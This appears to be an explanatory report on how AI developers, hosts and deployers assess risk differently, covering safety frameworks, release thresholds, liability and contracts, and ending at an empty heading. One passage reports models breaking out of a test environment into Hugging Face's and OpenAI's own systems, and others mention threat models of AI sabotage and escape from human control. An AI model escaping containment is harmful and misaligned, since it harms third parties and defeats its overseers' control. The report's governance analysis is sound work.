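# Who bears the costs when AI developers and deployers assess risk differently

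## Who builds, deploys and is exposed to an AI model, and why do they rate its risks differently?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data, that can do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. Most people encounter the model through a deployer, a business or public body that has built it into its own product or work, such as a bank's help line or a hospital's note-taking software. Developers and deployers can each assess a model's risks carefully and still disagree. Some of the harm falls on bystanders, the people and organisations that never agreed to use the model.

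### From the developer to the bystander

An online shop that sells kitchen appliances might want an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders. Rather than train a model, the shop rents one through a cloud host, a company that runs models on its own computers and charges for their use. The shop's staff write the assistant's instructions, connect it to the order records and put it on the site, where a customer, the user, types a question. One order is a birthday present being sent to the buyer's sister. A stranger poses as the buyer and complains that the parcel has not arrived. The assistant gives him the address of the sister, a bystander who has never visited the site.

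Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe much the same chain and call the person at its end the "recipient". Real chains are often longer because several deployers may work on one model, in sequence or side by side. The shop may well have bought its assistant from a software firm that had already adapted the model.

The developer knows the model best. It knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this to itself (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). It can retrain the model, withdraw it, or add safeguards such as refusals, filters or monitoring, which limit what the model will do or who may use it. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the files, so the developer cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can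 download and run.

A developer usually cannot see how a deployer uses its model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models on a service called Amazon Bedrock. After delivering its software, the developer has no access to the accounts that run it, the logs, or what customers type and receive, according to AWS's *Data protection* guidance. For certain models on the same service, however, customers must let AWS keep their data and share it with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention* guidance. How much a developer learns about the use of its model therefore depends partly on the terms that it, the host and the deployer accept.

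The host, which sits between the developer and the deployer, runs the computers and can cut a customer off. For some models, AWS keeps inputs and outputs for up to 30 days so that automated checks can look for abuse, and does not pass them to the developer, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* guidance. These checks might well miss the stranger's request, which looks like ordinary customer service to anyone who does not know who is asking. Hosts also divide the work with their customers in different ways. At Microsoft, the split depends on whether the customer buys a finished application, a platform to build on or bare computing infrastructure.

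The shop controls most of what made the leak possible: whether the assistant can read addresses, what proof of identity it asks for, and whether staff must approve its answers. The shop can read its own logs and complaints but cannot inspect the model's training. It may also find it hard to switch models, since *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that developers can lock customers in by bundling tools and set-up software with their models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert argued that the deployer should carry the main responsibility for privacy, because it picks the vendor and the contract terms and is the only party with a continuing relationship to the users and their data. That expert was writing from experience on the deployer's side, so the argument is harder to dismiss as self-serving.

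The customer sees one conversation and can double-check an answer or ask for a human. The sister does not see the conversation, cannot change anything, and may never learn that an AI system was involved.

No one in this chain has complete information about the risks. Reed and colleagues attribute this to commercial secrecy, to parties who do not realise that they have created a risk, and to risks that arise only when separate components are combined. The shop's leak could be of this last kind, since a model that tends to accommodate people who sound upset may be harmless in a recipe app, and a tool that looks up orders may be harmless when trained staff use it. The problem is smaller with single-purpose AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that developer and deployer often build such a system together, so both know the possible harms or can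 at least foresee them, whereas a general-purpose model puts much more distance between the developer's work and the eventual injury.

People often confuse the terms incident, flaw and vulnerability. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, such as the release of the address. A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. The assistant's tendency to give way to a plausible impostor was a flaw even before the stranger visited the site. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker can use, such as a bug that lets an intruder copy the order records without talking to the assistant. Flaws and vulnerabilities overlap, because attackers can use some flaws too. Definitions also vary. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred,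 and notes that the public databases of AI incidents use different definitions. Totals from two databases may therefore not be comparable.

### Why careful parties disagree

The developer might rate the shop's use of its model as low-risk while the shop's security manager rates it as high-risk, without either being careless.

They may stand to lose different things. The sister could lose her sense of safety at home because of the leak, while the shop could lose a few customers and the developer nothing that it would notice. This difference in stakes creates an external cost, which is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who decides. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a real case in which changes to Google's search algorithms, over which independent Turkish media outlets had no say, cut the outlets' traffic by 60–80%.

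In the same study, Allmendinger and colleagues roughly measured how far companies' lists of risks differ from the public's. They matched 1,901 recorded incidents to filings that the companies involved had made with the US securities regulator. For 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, a company had disclosed that kind of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, the share was 2%. Companies write these filings for investors, so the result doesn't show what their safety teams worried about in private. But it fits the idea that a company lists a harm once that harm threatens the company itself.

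Deployers create external costs too, for example when they use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through many actions with little human direction. The shop's assistant would become an agent if it could issue refunds and rebook deliveries by itself. When an attacker takes over an agent, the damage can spread to the deployer's customers and partners, and the deployer does not bear all of it. In the economic model of *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a deployer in this position may deploy more than is best for society, even when fear of attack already makes it hold back. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about developers whose models make cyberattacks easier, since the costs of those attacks fall mainly on the victims.

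Developers and deployers also rate risks differently because they have different information. The developer has seen in testing that the model gives in to people who sound upset, while the shop knows that its order records hold the addresses of people who never ordered anything. Predicting the leak requires both facts. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) gives an example from recruitment. The supplier of a hiring tool had focused its risk assessment on properties of the model, such as accuracy and fairness scores. The assessment did not fully address what happened around the model, such as recruiters tending to go along with a machine's output.

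Test results carry over poorly from one setting to another. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, qualities a shop would want. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. For small firms, *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered far less than a decision about how to set up the agent, which the firm had probably not made consciously. Developers test models on precisely specified tasks, whereas a busy shop owner may describe the job in a sentence. This finding concerns firms with few resources, so a large deployer with its own engineers may fare differently.

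*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends assigning each risk-management task to whichever party has the information and the ability to act. In the shop's case, the developer would tell its customers about the weakness, and the shop would restrict access to the addresses.

Two parties with the same facts and the same stakes can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The developer and the shop might agree that one conversation in 100,000 will leak an address, and the developer might find that tolerable while the shop does not. In some industries a public authority decides. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and the limit for failures that would prevent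 a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers set their own limits in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do, such as help with a certain kind of attack, and don't specify how likely or how severe the harm would be. Some developers treat reaching a threshold as a reason to stop, others as a reason to add protection.

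They also compare risk with different baselines. Many ask only how much risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose the shop's staff give out an address wrongly once in 10,000 conversations, last year's model did so once in 2,000, and the new one does so once in 5,000. The new model is a clear improvement on last year's but makes the mistake twice as often as the staff. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if everyone compares with the latest models, the total risk can rise unnoticed.

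People outside the company seldom help decide what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of zero on this point because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or a regulator. Reed and colleagues note that an AI agent built elsewhere may take risks that its user would refuse, and that the user may have no easy way to discover or correct this.

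Only the difference in stakes is an external cost in the strict sense. Parties could in principle close a gap in information by talking to each other, and two people who would suffer the same loss can still disagree about what risk is acceptable. In practice the three differences are linked, because a company that will not pay for a harm has less reason to look for it and may find it easier to call the remaining risk acceptable.

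### When the party that decides does not pay

The law can make whoever caused a bystander's loss pay for it. Under negligence, a party pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the shop might owe the sister compensation if it never checked whether the assistant would hand out addresses. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Product liability makes manufacturers liable for harm that defective products cause. These rules do not settle whether the sister would actually be paid, or by whom.

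Prices can also make sellers bear some of the cost of the risks they create for customers. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with restaurants and taxis. If diners know which restaurants are likely to poison them, they avoid those restaurants or pay less there, so the owner loses money from poor hygiene even without a lawsuit. Pedestrians buy nothing from the taxi driver who hits them, so unless the law makes the driver pay, the fare leaves out the cost of their injuries and people take too many taxis. In relation to the developer, the sister is in the pedestrian's position, and the shop is roughly in the diner's position if it knows the risk, which it often does not.

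Shavell's restaurant example also helps explain when a wrong estimate does damage. If the restaurant has to compensate every diner who falls ill, it hardly matters whether diners guess the risk correctly, because the meal's price already includes it and they will be compensated for their losses. The restaurant's estimate matters, and the restaurant pays if it is wrong. Shavell makes an exception for losses that money cannot make good, such as death. Without compensation, diners bear the consequences of their own guesses. Bystanders are worse off than the restaurant or its diners because they bear the consequences of guesses they did not make.

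Consider a release that would earn the developer 100 units and cause total losses of 150. If the developer had to cover all the losses and estimated them at 80, it would release the model, lose 50 overall and have good reason to estimate better next time. If it estimated them at 150, it would hold the model back. But if it had to cover only a tenth of the losses, it would release the model at any estimate below 1,000. Even if the shop passed on everything it knows about its order records and the sister protested that she never accepted the risk, the decision would stay the same unless the estimate rose to more than six times the true figure.

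The developer's own calculation can also make it too cautious, because it leaves out other people's gains as well as their losses. If customers and other businesses would gain a further 200 from the same release without paying the developer for it, society would be better off with the model, but a developer that had to cover every loss would withhold it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, finds that a developer may release too freely when openness attracts users and the harm from misuse falls on others. It may also restrict too much when paid access brings in revenue and people who could have used the model for defence don't get it.

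## What does a developer weigh when it decides to release a model, and what does it leave out?

Developers rarely publish the commercial factors in a release decision, such as the sales they expect or the customers they fear losing to a rival. They do publish safety frameworks, which describe the kinds of harm that can hold a model back. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover only very large harms. Under these frameworks, thousands of modest losses need not delay a release, even if they add up to a great deal of damage.

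### Which harms count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. The model must have a plausible route to causing the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no advanced AI. It must also be immediate or irreversible.

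Each tracked capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI will not release such a model until it has adequate safeguards. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. Reaching a threshold therefore delays a release only if the safeguards are not ready. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are ready, the company's leadership decides whether to release the model, and a board committee oversees that decision.

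The conditions exclude many harms. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it would deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. OpenAI points out that its other safety work addresses many smaller harms, so excluding a harm does not mean neglecting it. But the framework sets no threshold for the harms it excludes, and it does not require the company to bring them under control before releasing a model.

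Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophe" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, but sets no numerical threshold. It names four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research that speeds up AI progress dramatically. For new weapons, the concern is events at least as bad as COVID-19. Hacking is not one of the four, and Anthropic handles other concerns through its usage policy and separate research. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic makes weighing risks against benefits part of its policy. It says that its regular Risk Reports will explain whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify their risks.

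The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, hacking, AI research, models that might escape human control, and large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could add to expected harm on a severe scale, but gives no number for "severe". When a model reaches such a level, staff must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body inside the company must approve it before general release.

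The law sometimes sets a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company meets newer rules, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under that act, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so the act does not add up small losses either.

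### When a threshold delays a release

OpenAI first had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, in August 2026. It announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and said it would release the model soon, at first limiting the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

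OpenAI's highest rating therefore delayed Astra by weeks, though the 2025 framework had suggested a stronger response. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. For Astra, it paused certain training for two weeks, held back larger runs until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 18 August it promised a revised framework, but two weeks later it approved Astra's safeguards under the existing one.

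The delay did improve protection. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's filters and monitoring still have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI itself decided whether the remaining risk was small enough.

A release decision also comes too late to prevent some harms. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face bore part of the harm, even though OpenAI had not released the model involved. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

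### When a rival has already released something similar

A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because people can already get the same help elsewhere. This added danger is called marginal risk, and its size depends heavily on what counts as already available. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year prevents a developer from treating a dangerous model as harmless because a rival recently released a similar one.

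OpenAI does consider rivals at a later step, when it decides how much protection is enough. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune noted that before the 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

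Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. In the first version, it had promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research institute GovAI. It now separates the protections it plans to provide whatever others do from stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. It still undertakes to follow the stronger recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April it clarified that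 it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The argument is sound when the harm would happen anyway, but every developer can use it at once, each citing the others. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial check on this, because the company intends to describe the full risk of its models even where they add little to what rivals already offer, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

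### A release that passes every threshold

Suppose a developer can release a model now or in three months. Releasing now would earn it an extra 200 million dollars and cost it 30 million in expected losses, such as refunds, legal claims and lost reputation. It would also cost deployers 70 million through faults, leaks and repairs. Defenders, the people who protect computer systems, would lose 90 million because they would have three months less to fix weaknesses before attackers get the model. The public would lose 60 million, mostly to fraud. Each figure is the difference between the two dates, so it excludes harm that would happen either way.

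| Effect of releasing now (millions of dollars) | Developer's count | Society's count, without benefits to users | Society's count, with benefits to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | +200 | +200 | +200 |
| Developer's losses | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Deployers' losses | | −70 | −70 |
| Defenders' losses | | −90 | −90 |
| The public's losses | | −60 | −60 |
| Users' benefits beyond the price they pay | | | +80 |
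| Total | +170 | −50 | +30 |

The developer calculates a gain of 170 million, but when other parties' losses are included, society loses 50 million. Users may also gain more from the model than they pay for it. If that surplus is worth 80 million, society gains 30 million, and a regulator who counted only the harm would block a worthwhile release. The developer's decision to release is right only by luck, since it would have made the same decision if users had gained nothing.

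The table counts the full 200 million as new value. If 60 million of that were sales taken from rivals, the rivals' loss would cancel that part, and society would be 30 million worse off.

None of the frameworks would delay this release because of these losses. The losses total 250 million dollars, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions and California's threshold is 1 billion for a single incident. Spread over 10,000 deployers, 70 million dollars comes to 7,000 each, which is too little for most of them to investigate. Ten such releases in a few years would cost others 2.2 billion dollars, possibly without any incident that meets the act's definition of catastrophic. The developer could not easily find the true figures even if it wanted to, because the losses occur in systems it cannot see.

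The table also shows how marginal risk can mislead. If a rival were about to release an equally capable model, so that three quarters of every entry would arise anyway, society's gain from the release would shrink from 30 million to 7.5 million. The developer's own gain would stay at 170 million, because a customer won from a rival pays as much as any other. A rival's model usually makes a release less valuable as well as less harmful, but a developer that discounted only the harms would subtract losses of 62.5 million from the full gains of 280 million and report a benefit of 217.5 million.

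### The developers' case

In October 2026, a Politico interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how the company's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. Altman answered that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for what AI makes possible and the agency it gives them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. He would reject severe limits on access even if they guaranteed no major hacks and no scams, because he expects the good that people do with AI to exceed the bad by orders of magnitude. He thinks people should accept bounded risks that they understand, but not catastrophic ones.

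If Altman is right about the proportions, the benefits to users in the invented release might be 800 million instead of 80 million. Society would then gain 750 million, and a three-month delay would be a serious loss. The people who bore that loss would be hard to identify, because nobody records an incident when a small firm goes without software it could have had, or when a security team finds a weakness three months later than it might have.

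Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also argue in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A rule that only the richest developers could afford to meet would work against all three. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), OpenAI asks governments to require not only developers but also hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they each control. Some of the deployers' 70 million in the example might come from weak access controls, which deployers could fix more cheaply than anyone else.

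Altman compares AI with some misuse to AI that few people may use. A developer choosing a release date has options in between, such as waiting a few weeks, holding back certain functions or paying for more monitoring. It can't tell from the benefits of AI as a whole whether having one model three months sooner is worth the resulting losses. The gains and losses also fall on different people, and Altman's bargain includes no payment from those who gain to those who lose. In the example, parties other than the developer lose 220 million, and even if all the benefits to users went to those same parties, they would still be 140 million worse off.

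There is also dispute over who should decide which risks are bounded. Under the present frameworks, developers decide this themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a regulator, modelled on the American aviation authority, that could block or reverse the release of a model that fell short on public safety. OpenAI has moved some way towards outside rules. In August 2026 it backed the California act and asked for it to cover monitoring of models during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

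### Developers that took on other people's costs

Developers sometimes pay to protect people who are not their customers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet and rebuilt its monitoring, which it says caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was also protecting itself, because the same models had compromised parts of its internal research systems.

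Anthropic spends money to protect possible victims of chemical or biological attacks, who pay nothing for this. It has committed to maintaining automated filters on its models against known weapons of this kind, controlling which trusted users may bypass the filters, and rewarding outsiders who find ways around them, whether or not its rivals do the same. But the filters limit only what people can get from Anthropic's own models, and the company says it cannot guarantee that they will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

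Safeguards can also shift some of the burden of a model's risks from bystanders to deployers. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious link to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when a deployer's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI said that it expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately intended.

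### How far outsiders can check the sums

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than the frameworks contain. In its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report, it rated none of four dangers above "low", though the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for sabotage by AI systems had risen from "very low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. In his commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it had no duty to disclose. His approval depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst of them, which readers of the public version cannot verify.

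METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen more information than the public. It reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The objection is relevant because a model can also meet Anthropic's threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, and automation is plausibly a major cause.

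The August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but, in the company's view, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This does not settle whether the threshold is near, because Anthropic defines the threshold by the pace of AI progress, and its policy notes that making researchers twice as productive need not double that pace. The blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction than before, and that its best task-based tests could no longer measure much improvement.

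Outside review can still lead to corrections. METR wrote the second version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the February report. According to Anthropic's published version history, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, has had the power since April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic still selects the reviewers.

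The public cannot repeat METR's check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing it could add to the danger under review. The redactions also leave readers relying on METR's judgement, while METR relies on Anthropic for access. A deployer who wanted to check how Anthropic weighed less severe harms would have less to go on, because the policy behind these reports covers only catastrophic risks.

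## What does a release cost the businesses that build on the model, and what do their contracts give back?

Deployers see little of a developer's reasoning, so they have to check a model themselves before they rely on it. They pay for that checking, and for adapting when the model changes, is withdrawn or arrives late. How much a deployer can recover depends mainly on its contract, and a small business usually recovers very little.

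### Testing, filters and monitoring

The shop with the order assistant would want to know how often the assistant gives an address to the wrong person. Only the shop can find this out, because the rate depends on how it set up the assistant.

Such tests are expensive when the mistakes are rare. Suppose the shop will accept one wrongly disclosed address in 5,000 conversations. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, it needs about 15,000 realistic test conversations without a leak. If an employee takes a minute to read each one, the reading takes 250 hours and costs $7,500 at $30 an hour. Software could do most of the reading more cheaply, but staff would then have to check the software. If a leak turns up, the shop has to change something and start again.

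If ten thousand deployers each ran this test, they would spend 75 million dollars in total. Some of that is unavoidable, since every business has its own records and customers. But much of it might be spent rediscovering one weakness, the model's tendency to give in to people who sound upset, which the developer could measure once and report to everyone.

The costs continue after launch. The shop might add a filter that withholds any address until the customer has proved who they are, and pay someone to read the logs and follow up complaints. The filter will sometimes delay honest customers, who then ring the shop. The developer's safeguards can also add work. OpenAI's checks on Astra, for example, can stop a task that a deployer's software has started.

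The EU AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for businesses that use "high-risk" systems, such as those for credit scoring. They must train their staff, ensure that a person can intervene, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months (Teichmann, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). The logs can contain personal data, which the business then has to protect. This year the EU postponed many of these duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (Clyde & Co, *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments*, 2026). The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would do most of its testing and monitoring for its own protection.

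### Changes, withdrawals and delays

A deployer may have to repeat its tests whenever the developer replaces the model, since a new version can fix one problem and introduce another. Sometimes a model is withdrawn with little warning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For nineteen days, any business that had built on either model had to switch to another or suspend its service.

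Those businesses probably had little chance of compensation. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend access without liability, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of changes to companies' terms. Anthropic did not choose this withdrawal and presumably lost sales itself, so it would be hard to argue that it should have paid for its customers' losses too, though the customers had even less say in the withdrawal.

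A deployer can protect itself by building a product that can switch between models. The shop would then need to test a second model as thoroughly as the first, which would raise the cost of reading test conversations from 7,500 dollars to 15,000. It would also have to avoid becoming dependent on the developer's own set-up tools. A second model may not be worth the money for a shop that could answer customers by email for three weeks, but it may be for a hospital or a bank.

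Deployers may also have to wait longer for new models. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful new model before they share it with "trusted partners", a group of organisations that get early access. General release usually comes later still, so most businesses may wait more than a month, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The review is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for developers that decline. An earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days.

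Hayes and colleagues think the wait will make little difference to most companies' competitive position, because their rivals are waiting too. They see two exceptions: a rival may be a trusted partner (the order does not yet define who qualifies), or the new model may contain a fix that a business needs. If the next version would stop impostors from fooling the assistant, the shop has to live with the weakness for another month or pay someone to build a workaround. This is hardest on small firms, which have few engineers to spare.

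Hayes and colleagues do not quantify these costs. The review could also save deployers money, because if the government finds a serious weakness during the 30 days, the developer can deal with it before thousands of businesses have built products on the model.

### What a deployer can find out beforehand

A deployer that knows a model's weaknesses in advance can test for them first. Developers often release a new model with a system card that describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. A good card covers the model's purpose, its scores on standard tests, its known failures and how to use it safely. The shop might learn from the card that the model gives in to people who sound upset, if the developer tested for this and chose to publish the result.

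In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must give certain information to businesses that build the model into their own systems, and those businesses can ask for more where there are gaps. Teichmann notes that the businesses depend heavily on the quality and completeness of the developer's documents. The shop would receive this information directly if it had built its own assistant. If it bought the assistant from a software firm, the documents would go to that firm, and the shop would rely on the firm to pass on what matters.

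A business that trains the model further on its own data may count as the developer of a new model and take on documentation duties. The EU meant these duties to cover only the changes, but it has not clearly defined how much change makes a customer a developer. A small firm that adapts a model for legal advice may therefore have to pay a lawyer to find out which rules apply to it.

Once a deployer has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw that copy. But the Act relaxes some documentation duties for openly released models, partly because the developer no longer controls how people use them, and more of the responsibility then falls on the deployer.

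Developers vary widely in what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a piece of information a company could make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes in method, since the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

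| Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The three companies at the top all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may be able to get better information when a developer depends on them, but with only three companies this could be chance. Open-weight developers differed just as widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have far more influence, averaged 30.

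Developers publish many test results, but they often leave out too much about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well and still do badly with real customers. Developers were also especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what happens as a result. The shop would most like to have this information, because it would show what had already gone wrong at similar shops.

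### A flaw in the model or a mistake in its use

When something goes wrong, the two sides may disagree about whether the product was faulty. In one example from the law firm Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a supplier uses an AI coding tool to write software for a customer, and the tool introduces a security vulnerability. The customer will typically argue that this is no different from a programmer's mistake, because the supplier chose the tool, decided how to test the code and was paid to deliver something that works.

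Suppliers reply that an AI model's output varies and can contain errors, and that much depends on what the customer puts in and does with the result. A customer might supply bad data for a financial forecast, or act on the forecast without the human review the contract required. They also argue that if they faced unlimited claims, possibly years later, in return for a modest fee, they might not be able to offer the service.

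Morgan Lewis suggests dividing the risk according to who controlled what. The supplier would answer for a vulnerability already in the code it delivered. The customer would bear the loss if it changed the code without retesting it or ran it in an untested environment. This works well when the cause is clear, but the shop's leak had two causes. The shop could call the model's readiness to believe an impostor a flaw, though a more suspicious model would have annoyed thousands of honest customers as well as protecting the sister. The developer could answer that most customers want an assistant that takes people at their word, and that the shop gave the model access to addresses without asking for proof of identity.

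The shop could have prevented that leak with a simple identity check. Its case would be stronger if the developer had known of the weakness and kept quiet, because the shop could then argue that it had no reason to think the check was urgent. Whether that argument would win any money depends on what the developer promised.

### What the contract promises

The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published in July 2026, concludes that under English law, courts usually look at the contract first. It comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts. As Clyde & Co explains, the Taskforce thinks ordinary contract law can deal with AI. Courts can interpret the terms, decide who broke them and work out which losses followed, as with other products. Negligence matters mainly where there is no contract, as between the shop and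 the sister, or the contract does not cover the loss.

The Taskforce also concluded that an AI system cannot be liable, and that a business may have to answer for its system's output if it passes that output on as its own statement. So if the assistant promises a customer a refund, the shop may struggle to disown the promise. The developer's contract may also make the shop responsible for testing and supervising the assistant.

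Small customers seldom get to negotiate. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, a business accepts the contract by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the service. Separate Service Terms add further rules and take priority over the agreement if the two conflict. OpenAI last updated those terms on 13 November 2026.

#### Warranties

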